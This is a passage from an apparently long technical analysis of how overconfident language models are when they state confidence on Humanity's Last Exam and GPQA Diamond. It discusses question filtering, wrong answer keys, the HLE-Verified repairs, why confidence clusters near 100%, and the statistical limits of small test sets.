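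These comparisons don't rule out an effect of selection on the other models' results, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantial, and higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time on one collection of tests. Grok 2 is therefore more likely to miss a question that GPT-4o and o1 missed, and a later OpenAI model may repeat some of its predecessors' errors.

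Earlier experiments with deliberate filtering are consistent with this. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers took older tests of language understanding and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. Filtering with a stronger model lowered the scores of every model they tested. The filtered test could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but if accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, the overconfidence gap grows.

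Some of the shared failures persist in newer models. Sharma and colleagues found that all 29 of their models, including the much newer Claude Opus 4.7, missed the same 85 of the 513 questions, or 17%. If the models had guessed independently, they would all have missed about 5% of the questions, even with ten options per question.

The effect of question selection should still weaken as models improve, and the best model on the organisers' leaderboard now gets about 55% of the questions right. But in September 2026 the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the exam. If they judged "easy" by how current models performed, this new round of selection will raise those models' measured overconfidence.

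A question that every model fails may have a wrong answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option marked wrong. Six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

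## How much of the measured overconfidence comes from wrong answer keys?

When researchers at Alibaba corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration errors of seven models fell by between an eighth and a fifth. Wrong answer keys therefore make models look more overconfident than they are, but most of the error remained after the corrections.

One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question asks what fraction of the draft the main model should be expected to accept if both are the same model. The original key had "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences in how graphics chips run the two models. In theory the answer is exactly 1. A model that answered "exactly 1" with 95% confidence was right to be confident, but the original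 key marked it wrong, which lowered its accuracy and raised its measured overconfidence.

The size of this effect depends on how often a model knows the true answer. Suppose a share *w* of the questions have wrong keys. On those questions, the model gives the true answer with probability *t* and matches the wrong key with probability *m*. Correcting the keys raises its accuracy by:

w × (t − m)

Correcting the answer key doesn't change a model's confidence, so any rise in measured accuracy shrinks the overconfidence gap by the same amount. If 20% of the keys are wrong, and the model gives the true answer to half of those questions and matches the wrong key on 5% of them, correcting the keys raises its accuracy by 9 percentage points. A weak model that misses all of those questions under either key gains nothing.

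The exam's filter probably increased the share of wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key could pass even when the models answered it correctly. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter. Human reviewers would then have had to catch them.

### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientific research, announced that about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were probably incorrect or misleading. It used human review and AI analysis to check the answers against published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called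 HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

A conflict with the literature is a good reason to doubt an answer key, but the key may still be right, because published papers can be mistaken or describe different conditions from those in the question. The 29% is therefore better read as the share of doubtful keys than as the share of wrong ones.

In April 2025, according to Scale AI, the organisers removed faulty questions that people had reported through a bug bounty and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions. The faults that FutureHouse found remained after this clean-up. The original review had also missed them. Specialists had written the questions to be as hard as possible, but the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

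Phan and colleagues responded to the audit in an appendix to their paper. They had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. With a single reviewer the rate was 25%, presumably because one person sometimes rejects a correct answer. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. The 18% figure partly confirms the audit and is about three-fifths of the audit's rate, although the audit measured conflict with the literature and the review measured disagreement among experts.

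### How HLE-Verified checked the whole exam

FutureHouse did not examine mathematics, the exam's largest subject. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues released HLE-Verified, which covers all 2,500 questions.

Outside specialists first judged each question's statement, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where they consistently disagreed with the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they judged the statement and the answer sound. The review kept 668 questions unchanged.

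Next, two independent teams of specialists, most of them researchers at master's or doctoral level, proposed corrections to the faulty questions where they could do so without changing what the question was meant to test. AI models also suggested repairs and audited the results, and in-house experts settled the final wording. This stage produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unusual assumption. The blog post *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* gives slightly different counts, 641 unchanged and 1,170 revised, which suggests that the team reclassified 27 questions between versions.

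Some of the 1,143 corrected questions already had the right answer and needed a change only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's mark. The 689 uncertain questions aren't necessarily faulty either. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and tended to class a question as uncertain if its field had looser standards for checking an answer.

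### What the repairs did to accuracy and calibration error

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts per question. Newer models have since superseded all seven models in their results table. The first two columns of figures below come from that table, and the last column is their sum.

| Model, all questions | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Accuracy + error |
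|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 96 → 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 79 → 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 78 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 85 → 85 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 96 → 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 81 → 82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 93 → 92 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 points and its calibration error fell by 9, so the sum of the two barely changed. For the other six models, the sum changed by at most 1.5 points. When a model is overconfident at all confidence levels, this sum roughly tracks its mean confidence, so it should stay steady if the grading changed but the confidence did not. Zhai and colleagues also measured confidence directly and found that the average change over all questions was close to zero.

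A second comparison covers only the questions whose statement or answer the team had corrected. The effect there is much larger.

| Model, repaired questions only | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Accuracy + error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.99 → 48.93 | 74 → 45 | 93 → 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.03 → 50.16 | 59 → 27 | 79 → 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.44 → 52.48 | 63 → 28 | 77 → 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.20 → 48.16 | 70 → 39 | 84 → 87 |
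| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2 → 48.48 | 79 → 44 | 93 → 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.87 → 47.45 | 70 → 28 | 78 → 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.25 → 43.07 | 83 → 47 | 91 → 90 |

Repairing these questions raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points but changed the sum of accuracy and calibration error by about 3 points at most, upward for some models and downward for others. Before the repairs, GPT-5.2 answered one in seven of these questions correctly and had a calibration error of 63, more than half of which came from faults in the questions and their answer keys.

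Comparing the two tables gives an estimate of the share of questions that were repaired. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the repaired questions and 9.95 on the full set, so the repaired questions should make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. In the exam's launch results, o1 had an overconfidence gap of 85 points. Correcting these questions would have cut that gap to no less than 59, even if o1 had known the true answer to every one of them.

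Wrong answer keys also don't explain why some models look almost certain of every answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and calibration error add up to 96 before the keys were repaired and 97 after. For a model that is always certain, they would add up to 100.

### How far can the repairs be trusted?

The main reason for doubt is that AI models helped with the repairs. In one prompt that Zhai and colleagues publish, a model reads other models' earlier responses and then proposes a correct answer. In another, a model picks the best of three candidate repairs or rejects them all. Zhai and colleagues treat this output as supporting evidence and leave the final decision to human experts. But an expert who is unsure about a very hard question may accept an answer that several models agree on. If that answer is wrong, it becomes the new key, and the models under test are marked correct for giving it.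 Their measured accuracy would then be too high and their calibration error too low.

The results don't rule this out. All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and, if those are 26% of the total, about 24% on the rest. The models' scores were also closer together on the repaired questions, ranging from 43% to 52%, compared with about 24% to 48% on the rest.

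An innocent explanation is also possible, because an easy question could pass the exam's filter if its key was wrong, so the corrected questions should be easier than the rest. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the other questions, since they probably include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong keys. The published figures can't separate these explanations, but repairs by experts who had seen no model's answers could.

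The organisers estimate that 15.4% of the questions are faulty. At that rate, if each correction helped the models as much as in HLE-Verified, calibration error would fall by about 5 or 6 points, compared with 7 to 10 points if 26% were faulty.

The uncertain questions, which make up 28% of the exam, could push the estimate the other way. If all of them were as faulty as the repaired ones, and correcting them helped each model as much, the seven models' calibration errors would fall by roughly another 8 to 11 points. The errors would then range from about 24 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 53 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so even under this extreme assumption the models would not be well calibrated.

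Alibaba develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in how the exam ranks them, but the results show no sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points of accuracy, compared with an average of 9.0. The order of the models by accuracy stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with which it had been tied.

That tie seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence, because the two models have identical accuracy before the repairs, both on the full set and on the repaired questions. The gains in Zhai and colleagues' text also differ from those in their table, usually by less than a point, and they name an eighth model, Qwen3.5-Plus, that is missing from the table. None of this changes the overall pattern, but differences of a point or so between models mean little here.

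### Do models notice a faulty question?

A model can sometimes detect a faulty question, although it has no way to detect a wrong answer key. In one chemistry question, the molecular masses were wrong and no solution could satisfy all the conditions. A well-calibrated model should assign lower confidence to its answer to a question like that.

Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions with faulty statements. Mean confidence rose for every model after the repair, by 1.83 to 11.08 points. They suggest that low confidence could help benchmark builders find noisy questions.

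The rise is consistent with models detecting missing or contradictory information, though at the lower end, where confidence drops by only 2 points on a defective question, it is too small to be of much use. Zhai and colleagues report in their summary a strong association between confidence and errors in "the problem statement or reference answer", but this comparison tests only errors in statements, not wrong answer keys. Among the questions that failed the first check, faulty statements were much rarer than faulty answers, which helps to explain why average confidence over the whole exam hardly changed.

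High confidence is a better sign of a wrong key, especially when several models agree on an answer that the key rejects, but a human still has to check each case.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers have since released two new versions of the exam. They regularly update one of them, HLE-Rolling, to fix errors that users report and add new questions. This should reduce the number of wrong keys over time, but it makes scores from different dates harder to compare, since changes to the questions could change a model's calibration error. Phan and colleagues describe the plan for HLE-Rolling but don't report accuracy or calibration results for it.

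HLE-Diamond, released in September 2026, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs independent tests of AI models, adopted it in place of the original exam. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Newer models have since scored higher, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon at 71.3%.

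These are all accuracy figures. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question and has another model compare the answer with the key, according to its methods document, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm lists no calibration measure for the exam.

Confidence scores would be informative here because the knowledge half is harder than the reasoning half. Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. If it is equally confident on both, its overconfidence is 20 percentage points higher on the knowledge questions.

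## Why do models so often say they are 90% to 100% sure?

Many models state their confidence as one of a few round numbers near the top of the scale, on easy and hard questions alike. Question selection and wrong answer keys lower a model's measured accuracy, but they don't explain this high confidence. Experiments support some proposed causes, while others are still conjecture.

### How tightly the figures cluster

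*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four reasoning models on up to 500 questions from each of several exams, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The models rated their confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" (counted as 5%) to "Almost certain" (95%). The table adds each model's accuracy to its ECE to give an upper limit on its mean confidence. These limits are approximate because some answers had no valid confidence rating.

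| Model | MMLU-Pro: accuracy (%) | Accuracy + ECE | HLE: accuracy (%) | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 95 | 32 | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 87 | 92 | 9 | 76 |
| Kimi K2 | 83 | 94 | 20 | 86 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 86 | 91 | 7 | 50 |

For the first three models, accuracy is more than 60 points lower on HLE than on MMLU-Pro, but the sum is only 8 to 16 points lower. GPT-oss-120B's mean confidence on HLE, however, was at most about 50%, so very high confidence is not inevitable, even on questions a model nearly always gets wrong.

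*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured this clustering in more detail on easier questions, which covered general knowledge, simple mathematics and common misconceptions. It asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

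Newer models differ in how often they state 90% to 100% confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit, Sánchez gave models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence on all 123 answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, and the grader marked 83% of the answers right. Claude Fable 5 put 97 of its 123 answers in that range and 20 in the 80s. It got 95% of the first group right and 65% of the second, so its lower confidence was somewhat informative. The audit did not test science. The grading software also rejected some correct answers for their format, such as a date written another way, so the true overconfidence was probably smaller.

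The most extreme clustering comes from small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, although only 57% were right. Cacioli's earlier work found rates above 90% in other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In Kumaran's tests, the larger Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence on 292 of 296 MMLU-Pro answers and got 60% right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three small reasoning models on mathematics questions. They stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

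Small commercial models vary more. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had models score students' work. Gemini Lite's mean confidence was 99% where human scorers agreed and 98% where they disagreed. Claude Haiku's fell from 91% to 83%, and GPT Nano's from 82% to 77%.

### Do models copy the way people write percentages?

Models may favor "90%" and "100%" because people write these numbers far more often than "83%" in the text used for training. Dai and Wang suggested this explanation and tested part of it with unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible values (19%) are multiples of five, yet 58% of GPT-5.2's responses and 68% of Qwen3-30B's were multiples of five. Qwen3-30B also gave numbers well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

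These experiments show that even frontier models prefer round numbers when the scale gives them little reason to. The link to training text is an interpretation, and it explains why models give round numbers better than why they give high ones, since 20% and 50% are also round.

In a second test, Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 and left the top at 100. The responses crowded closer to the top, whereas a model that used the scale as instructed would have moved its moderate confidences to the middle of the new range. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that models partly produce numbers out of habit, regardless of what those numbers mean on the scale.

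### Does training reward high confidence?

Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their responses. If raters prefer confident answers, models may learn to sound confident. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people thought an answer more likely to be right when it opened with "I am sure", which supports the idea that raters prefer confident answers. The experiment doesn't show that training on ratings raises the percentages models state. Testing that would require comparing the same model's percentages before and after such training.

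Human preference is a plausible cause, but it has not yet been tested directly. The closest evidence, from 2023, partly contradicts it. According to Cacioli, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, although still too high.

Another proposed cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that, as with the public rankings discussed above, a model can earn credit by guessing but not by answering "I don't know".

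This is theory, and it more directly explains why a model answers than why it then writes "95%". Under such a reward, a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states 20% or 99% confidence. The reward does not directly favor the higher number, but it also does not correct a model that already tends to state high confidence.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* shows that this habit can persist even after training meant to improve calibration. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalised miscalibration. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence stayed concentrated on a few values and became no more useful for identifying wrong answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the outputs it tries, and the paper proves that the adjustment to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If the model states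 20% once in 1,000 attempts, even a large benefit from doing so has little effect. After training, accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only about 10% lower.

### Does long reasoning talk a model into its answer?

A reasoning model may write several pages in support of an answer before it states its confidence, and those pages could make the answer look better supported than it is. Kumaran cites two papers whose titles suggest opposite effects: reasoning makes models more self-confident, especially when they are wrong (Fu and colleagues), and reasoning models express their confidence better (Yoon and colleagues).

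Kumaran's results include Qwen3 235B, a large open model, with and without reasoning. On MMLU-Pro without reasoning, its accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 31 points, so its mean confidence was at most about 75%. With reasoning, its accuracy was 87% and its ECE was 5 points, so its mean confidence was between 82% and 92%. Reasoning therefore raised its confidence, but it raised its accuracy much more, and calibration improved.

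The effect could differ on questions that reasoning doesn't help a model solve. With reasoning, Qwen3 235B got 9% of the HLE questions right and had an ECE of 67 points, but Kumaran did not test it on that exam without reasoning. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on nearly every answer with its reasoning switched off.

### Where the number forms inside a model

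*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers read and altered the activations of Gemma, an open model. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The experiments indicate that Gemma computes its confidence while it answers, before anyone asks for it. It stores the result in the activations computed just after the answer and retrieves it when someone asks for a confidence figure. The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities.

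Kumaran's results suggest that this signal partly reflects something other than the chance of being right. Each model went through three steps:

1. It answered a question.
2. In a separate call, it stated its confidence in the answer.
3. It then decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted the decision in the third step better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, exam and prompt, the AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for the decision.

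This difference could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below some confidence level. Its confidence would then predict that decision almost perfectly, however well or badly it predicted whether the answer was correct. So, for the models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

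On this evidence, a stated "95%" partly measures how likely the model is to stick to its answer. The analysis assumes, though, that token probabilities capture most of the information the model's confidence carries about whether the answer is correct.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies circuits (groups of connected components inside a model) that inflate the model's stated confidence when its answer is wrong.

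Some models contain better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence conveys. Cacioli trained a simple classifier to predict from Gemma 3 4B's activations whether each answer was right. The best version had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a model stated high confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. After they rewarded the model for accurate confidence, its overconfidence gap fell from 52 points to about 5, while its accuracy rose by only about one point. They conclude that the training sharpened a signal the model already had.

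Cacioli's classifier learned from the answer key, so its results show that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model has its own better estimate and fails to state it. A similar classifier had a smaller advantage in a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. It reached only about 0.66 on multiple-choice factual questions, the same as the model's token probabilities, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence. The work on activations used only open models, so its results may not carry over to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

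### What changes with the wording of the request

Asking for a verbal label instead of a number helped somewhat in Kumaran's tests. Four models that answered without reasoning gave their confidence both as one of ten labels and as a number from 0 to 100. Calibration error was lower with the labels in six of eight comparisons. However, the highest label counted as only 95%, which by itself limits overconfidence a little.

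The effect of the number scale is less certain. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which improved their measure of discrimination (1 is ideal) from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4 Maverick. But some of their figures are hard to reconcile. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of its answers, and was right on 79% of those and 78% overall, its AUROC on a single set of questions could be at most about 0.57, but they report 0.79. Their figures are averages over three sets, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the small advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication.

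*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared prompts for models that evaluate other models' answers. A scale from 0 to 100 worked better than one from 0 to 1, and letting the model express uncertainty in its reasoning also helped. Dai and Wang also tried telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, but this made almost no difference to discrimination.

A model's confidence may also depend on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rate their confidence in each option of a four-option question, with the option presented as either the model's own answer or a user's. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that models are overconfident in answers they regard as their own.

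HLE's prompt has models state their confidence immediately after their own answers, so this effect may contribute to the benchmark's high calibration errors. Asking for confidence in a separate conversation isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. When Kumaran did so with a prompt that still described the answer as the model's own, confidence remained far above accuracy on HLE. Kumaran did not ask the same models within the original conversation, so the results don't show whether the separation helped.

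A model may also give too little weight to the alternatives when it judges its answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has a model generate alternative answers and checks its confidence in the original against them. This corrects the confidence figure, which is different from prompting a model to list alternatives before it commits to an answer.

Asking a model for its confidence before it answers would probably measure something different. If the signal behind stated confidence forms as the model answers, a model asked beforehand would have to rely more on how difficult the question looks. This is an inference from the experiments on Gemma, which examined confidence stated after an answer.

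## What happens on GPQA and other question sets that models now mostly answer correctly?

Leading models now answer more than 90% of GPQA Diamond correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence on average. A model with 93% accuracy can't have an overconfidence gap above 7 percentage points, even if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its confidence in the few answers it gets wrong then matters most, but a set of 198 questions yields too few wrong answers to measure that well.

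### The human scores

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that the specialists who tested GPQA's questions scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most skilled outsiders got wrong.

The filter for GPQA Diamond selected questions based on human answers, whereas the one for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) selected questions that models got wrong. Diamond's filter therefore doesn't build overconfidence into models' results in the same way. It should also leave fewer wrong answer keys, because two specialists had to agree with each one. But the specialists' 65% score isn't a human baseline for Diamond, which includes only questions they got right. The human scores usually quoted also measure only accuracy, not how well specialists knew when they were wrong.

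### Measured confidence on GPQA

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on GPQA and four other question sets. They asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 using four prompts, which ranged from a plain request for an answer and a confidence to a request for five guesses with a confidence for each. On average, the prompt made little difference.

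All four models scored above 90% on two older sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and were fairly well calibrated there. On GPQA, their accuracy was roughly 10 to 20 points lower and their expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest ECE on GPQA. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence on the three hardest sets, including GPQA.

Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If confidence had stayed the same, an overconfident model's ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points, so mean confidence probably rose by about 5 points.

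The effect is easier to see on questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence. More reasoning raised it by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude over all five question sets.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions for three mid-sized open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The prompt asked each model to reflect on how certain it was without solving the problem again. The average AUROC was 0.75. Averaging the stated confidence over up to eight attempts per question raised it to 0.81. The paper doesn't report calibration error, because the researchers wanted a measure that ignores how a model uses the percentage scale.

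Calibration errors on GPQA for the frontier models of 2026 are scarce.

### How high accuracy shrinks the error

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists GPQA scores of 53.6% for GPT-4o, 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If each model had stated 95% confidence in every answer, their calibration errors would have been about 41, 12 and 4 percentage points. The error would have fallen by about 90% from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 without any model becoming better at judging its answers.

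In the tests by Mei and colleagues, Gemini's ECE and accuracy had a correlation of −1 across the five question sets, so its accuracy on a set was enough to predict its ECE. The correlation for Claude was weaker, at −0.69, because Claude remained fairly well calibrated even on sets where its accuracy was low.

A hypothetical model that answers 184 of the 198 Diamond questions correctly (93%) and states 95% confidence every time has a calibration error of only 2 percentage points. But a user can't use its confidence to find the 14 mistakes, because it is the same for right and wrong answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

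The second model assigns 98% confidence to 178 answers, of which 175 are right, and 45% to the other 20, of which 9 are right. Its ECE is 0.3 points and its AUROC is 0.87. A chemist who checked only the 20 low-confidence answers would find 11 of the 14 mistakes. The two models' calibration errors differ by less than 2 points, but only the second model has useful confidence scores.

Claims of good calibration on easy exams therefore need care. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave 20 models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and concluded that their confidence was well calibrated. More than 90% of the answers with the lowest self-reported uncertainty were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. Since average accuracy across all the models was 81%, this is good evidence of discrimination. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because the models rated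 their uncertainty from 0 to 10 instead of stating a probability, and the best model got 94.6% right overall.

### Why 198 questions are too few

If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 95% confidence to every answer on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy will typically differ from 95% by about 1.6 points through chance alone. A measured gap of 2 points is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

Estimating the error across the whole confidence scale is harder. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives an approximate limit on how precisely any method can do this in the worst case:

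δ = (L × ε / n)^(1/3)

Here ε is the model's error rate and n is the number of questions. L caps how abruptly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence rises, and Wang sets it to 1 when comparing benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, Wang assumes that models get half the questions wrong, which gives a limit of 13.6 points. At an error rate of 7%, the limit is about 7 points, as large as the calibration error of a model with that error rate that is always certain. Reducing the limit to 2 points at the same error rate would take about 8,750 questions. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures show the limit's approximate scale, not its exact value.

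Discrimination is also hard to measure when mistakes are rare. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for their confidence on 1,500 MMLU questions, divided into six groups of 250. The typical model made 20 mistakes in a group, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was about 0.2 wide. A model that makes 14 or fewer mistakes on GPQA Diamond would usually have an even wider interval.

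In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.79 against 0.87). These accuracies correspond to 4 and 6 mistakes in 108 answers each, so the difference in AUROC depends on only ten mistakes and is weak evidence of which model's confidence is more useful.

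AUROC can also rise because a model makes fewer mistakes, not because it is less confident in the ones it makes. Cacioli found an AUROC of 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions on which the older one had been confidently wrong. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower. Its mean confidence was 91% on 32 questions that it got wrong and the older model had answered correctly.

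Even a few wrong answer keys would matter at this level of accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions because stronger models favoured an answer other than the key. The paper treats the keys as correct and suggests that the models were misled by the plausible wrong options that GPQA's writers had designed. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two Claude models did choose the same wrong option on GPQA more often than chance would predict. But if three of the six keys were wrong, they could account for about a fifth of a leading model's 14 apparent mistakes, and high confidence in those answers would be justified.

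Larger question sets provide more mistakes to study. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 87% of 11,999 questions from MMLU-Pro and 67% of 8,000 from SuperGPQA, which leaves about 1,560 mistakes on the first set and 2,640 on the second.

### Refusals and missing answers

Claude Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond was either 93.18% or 55.56%, depending on how Vals AI scored refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, attributes the difference to Anthropic's safety filters, which screened every prompt before it reached the model and blocked many questions on biology and chemistry. For the higher score, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions. The lower score counts every refusal as a failure.

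The difference is about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place. If both scores come from the same responses, the filters blocked 75 to 88 questions, and Fable 5 answered 89% to 100% of the others correctly. Neither published score therefore measures how well Fable 5 answers GPQA questions.

The effect on a calibration figure could be just as large. Suppose a model refuses 80 of the 198 questions, states 95% confidence on the other 118, and gets 110 of those right. The table shows its accuracy and ECE under five scoring rules.

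| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 93.2 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, with 0% confidence | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Random answers at 25% confidence, 20 of them right | 65.7 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, with 50% confidence | 55.6 | 21.3 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | 55.6 | 41.5 |

The last rule, which the UK AI Security Institute's version of HLE uses, would make this model look extremely overconfident, although a refusal contains no claim to be right. Leaving refusals out avoids that, but the result then applies to a smaller exam with a different mix of subjects. If Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions, the calibration error combines the results of two models. The clearest report would give the number of refusals and calculate calibration only for the questions that the model itself answered.

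Technical failures can have the same effect. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a limit on response length cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to GPQA Diamond. The model scored 82 out of 198 in the first run, with 103 unreadable responses counted as wrong, but 86% of its readable responses were correct. The researchers then raised the limit and reran the questions that had unreadable responses.

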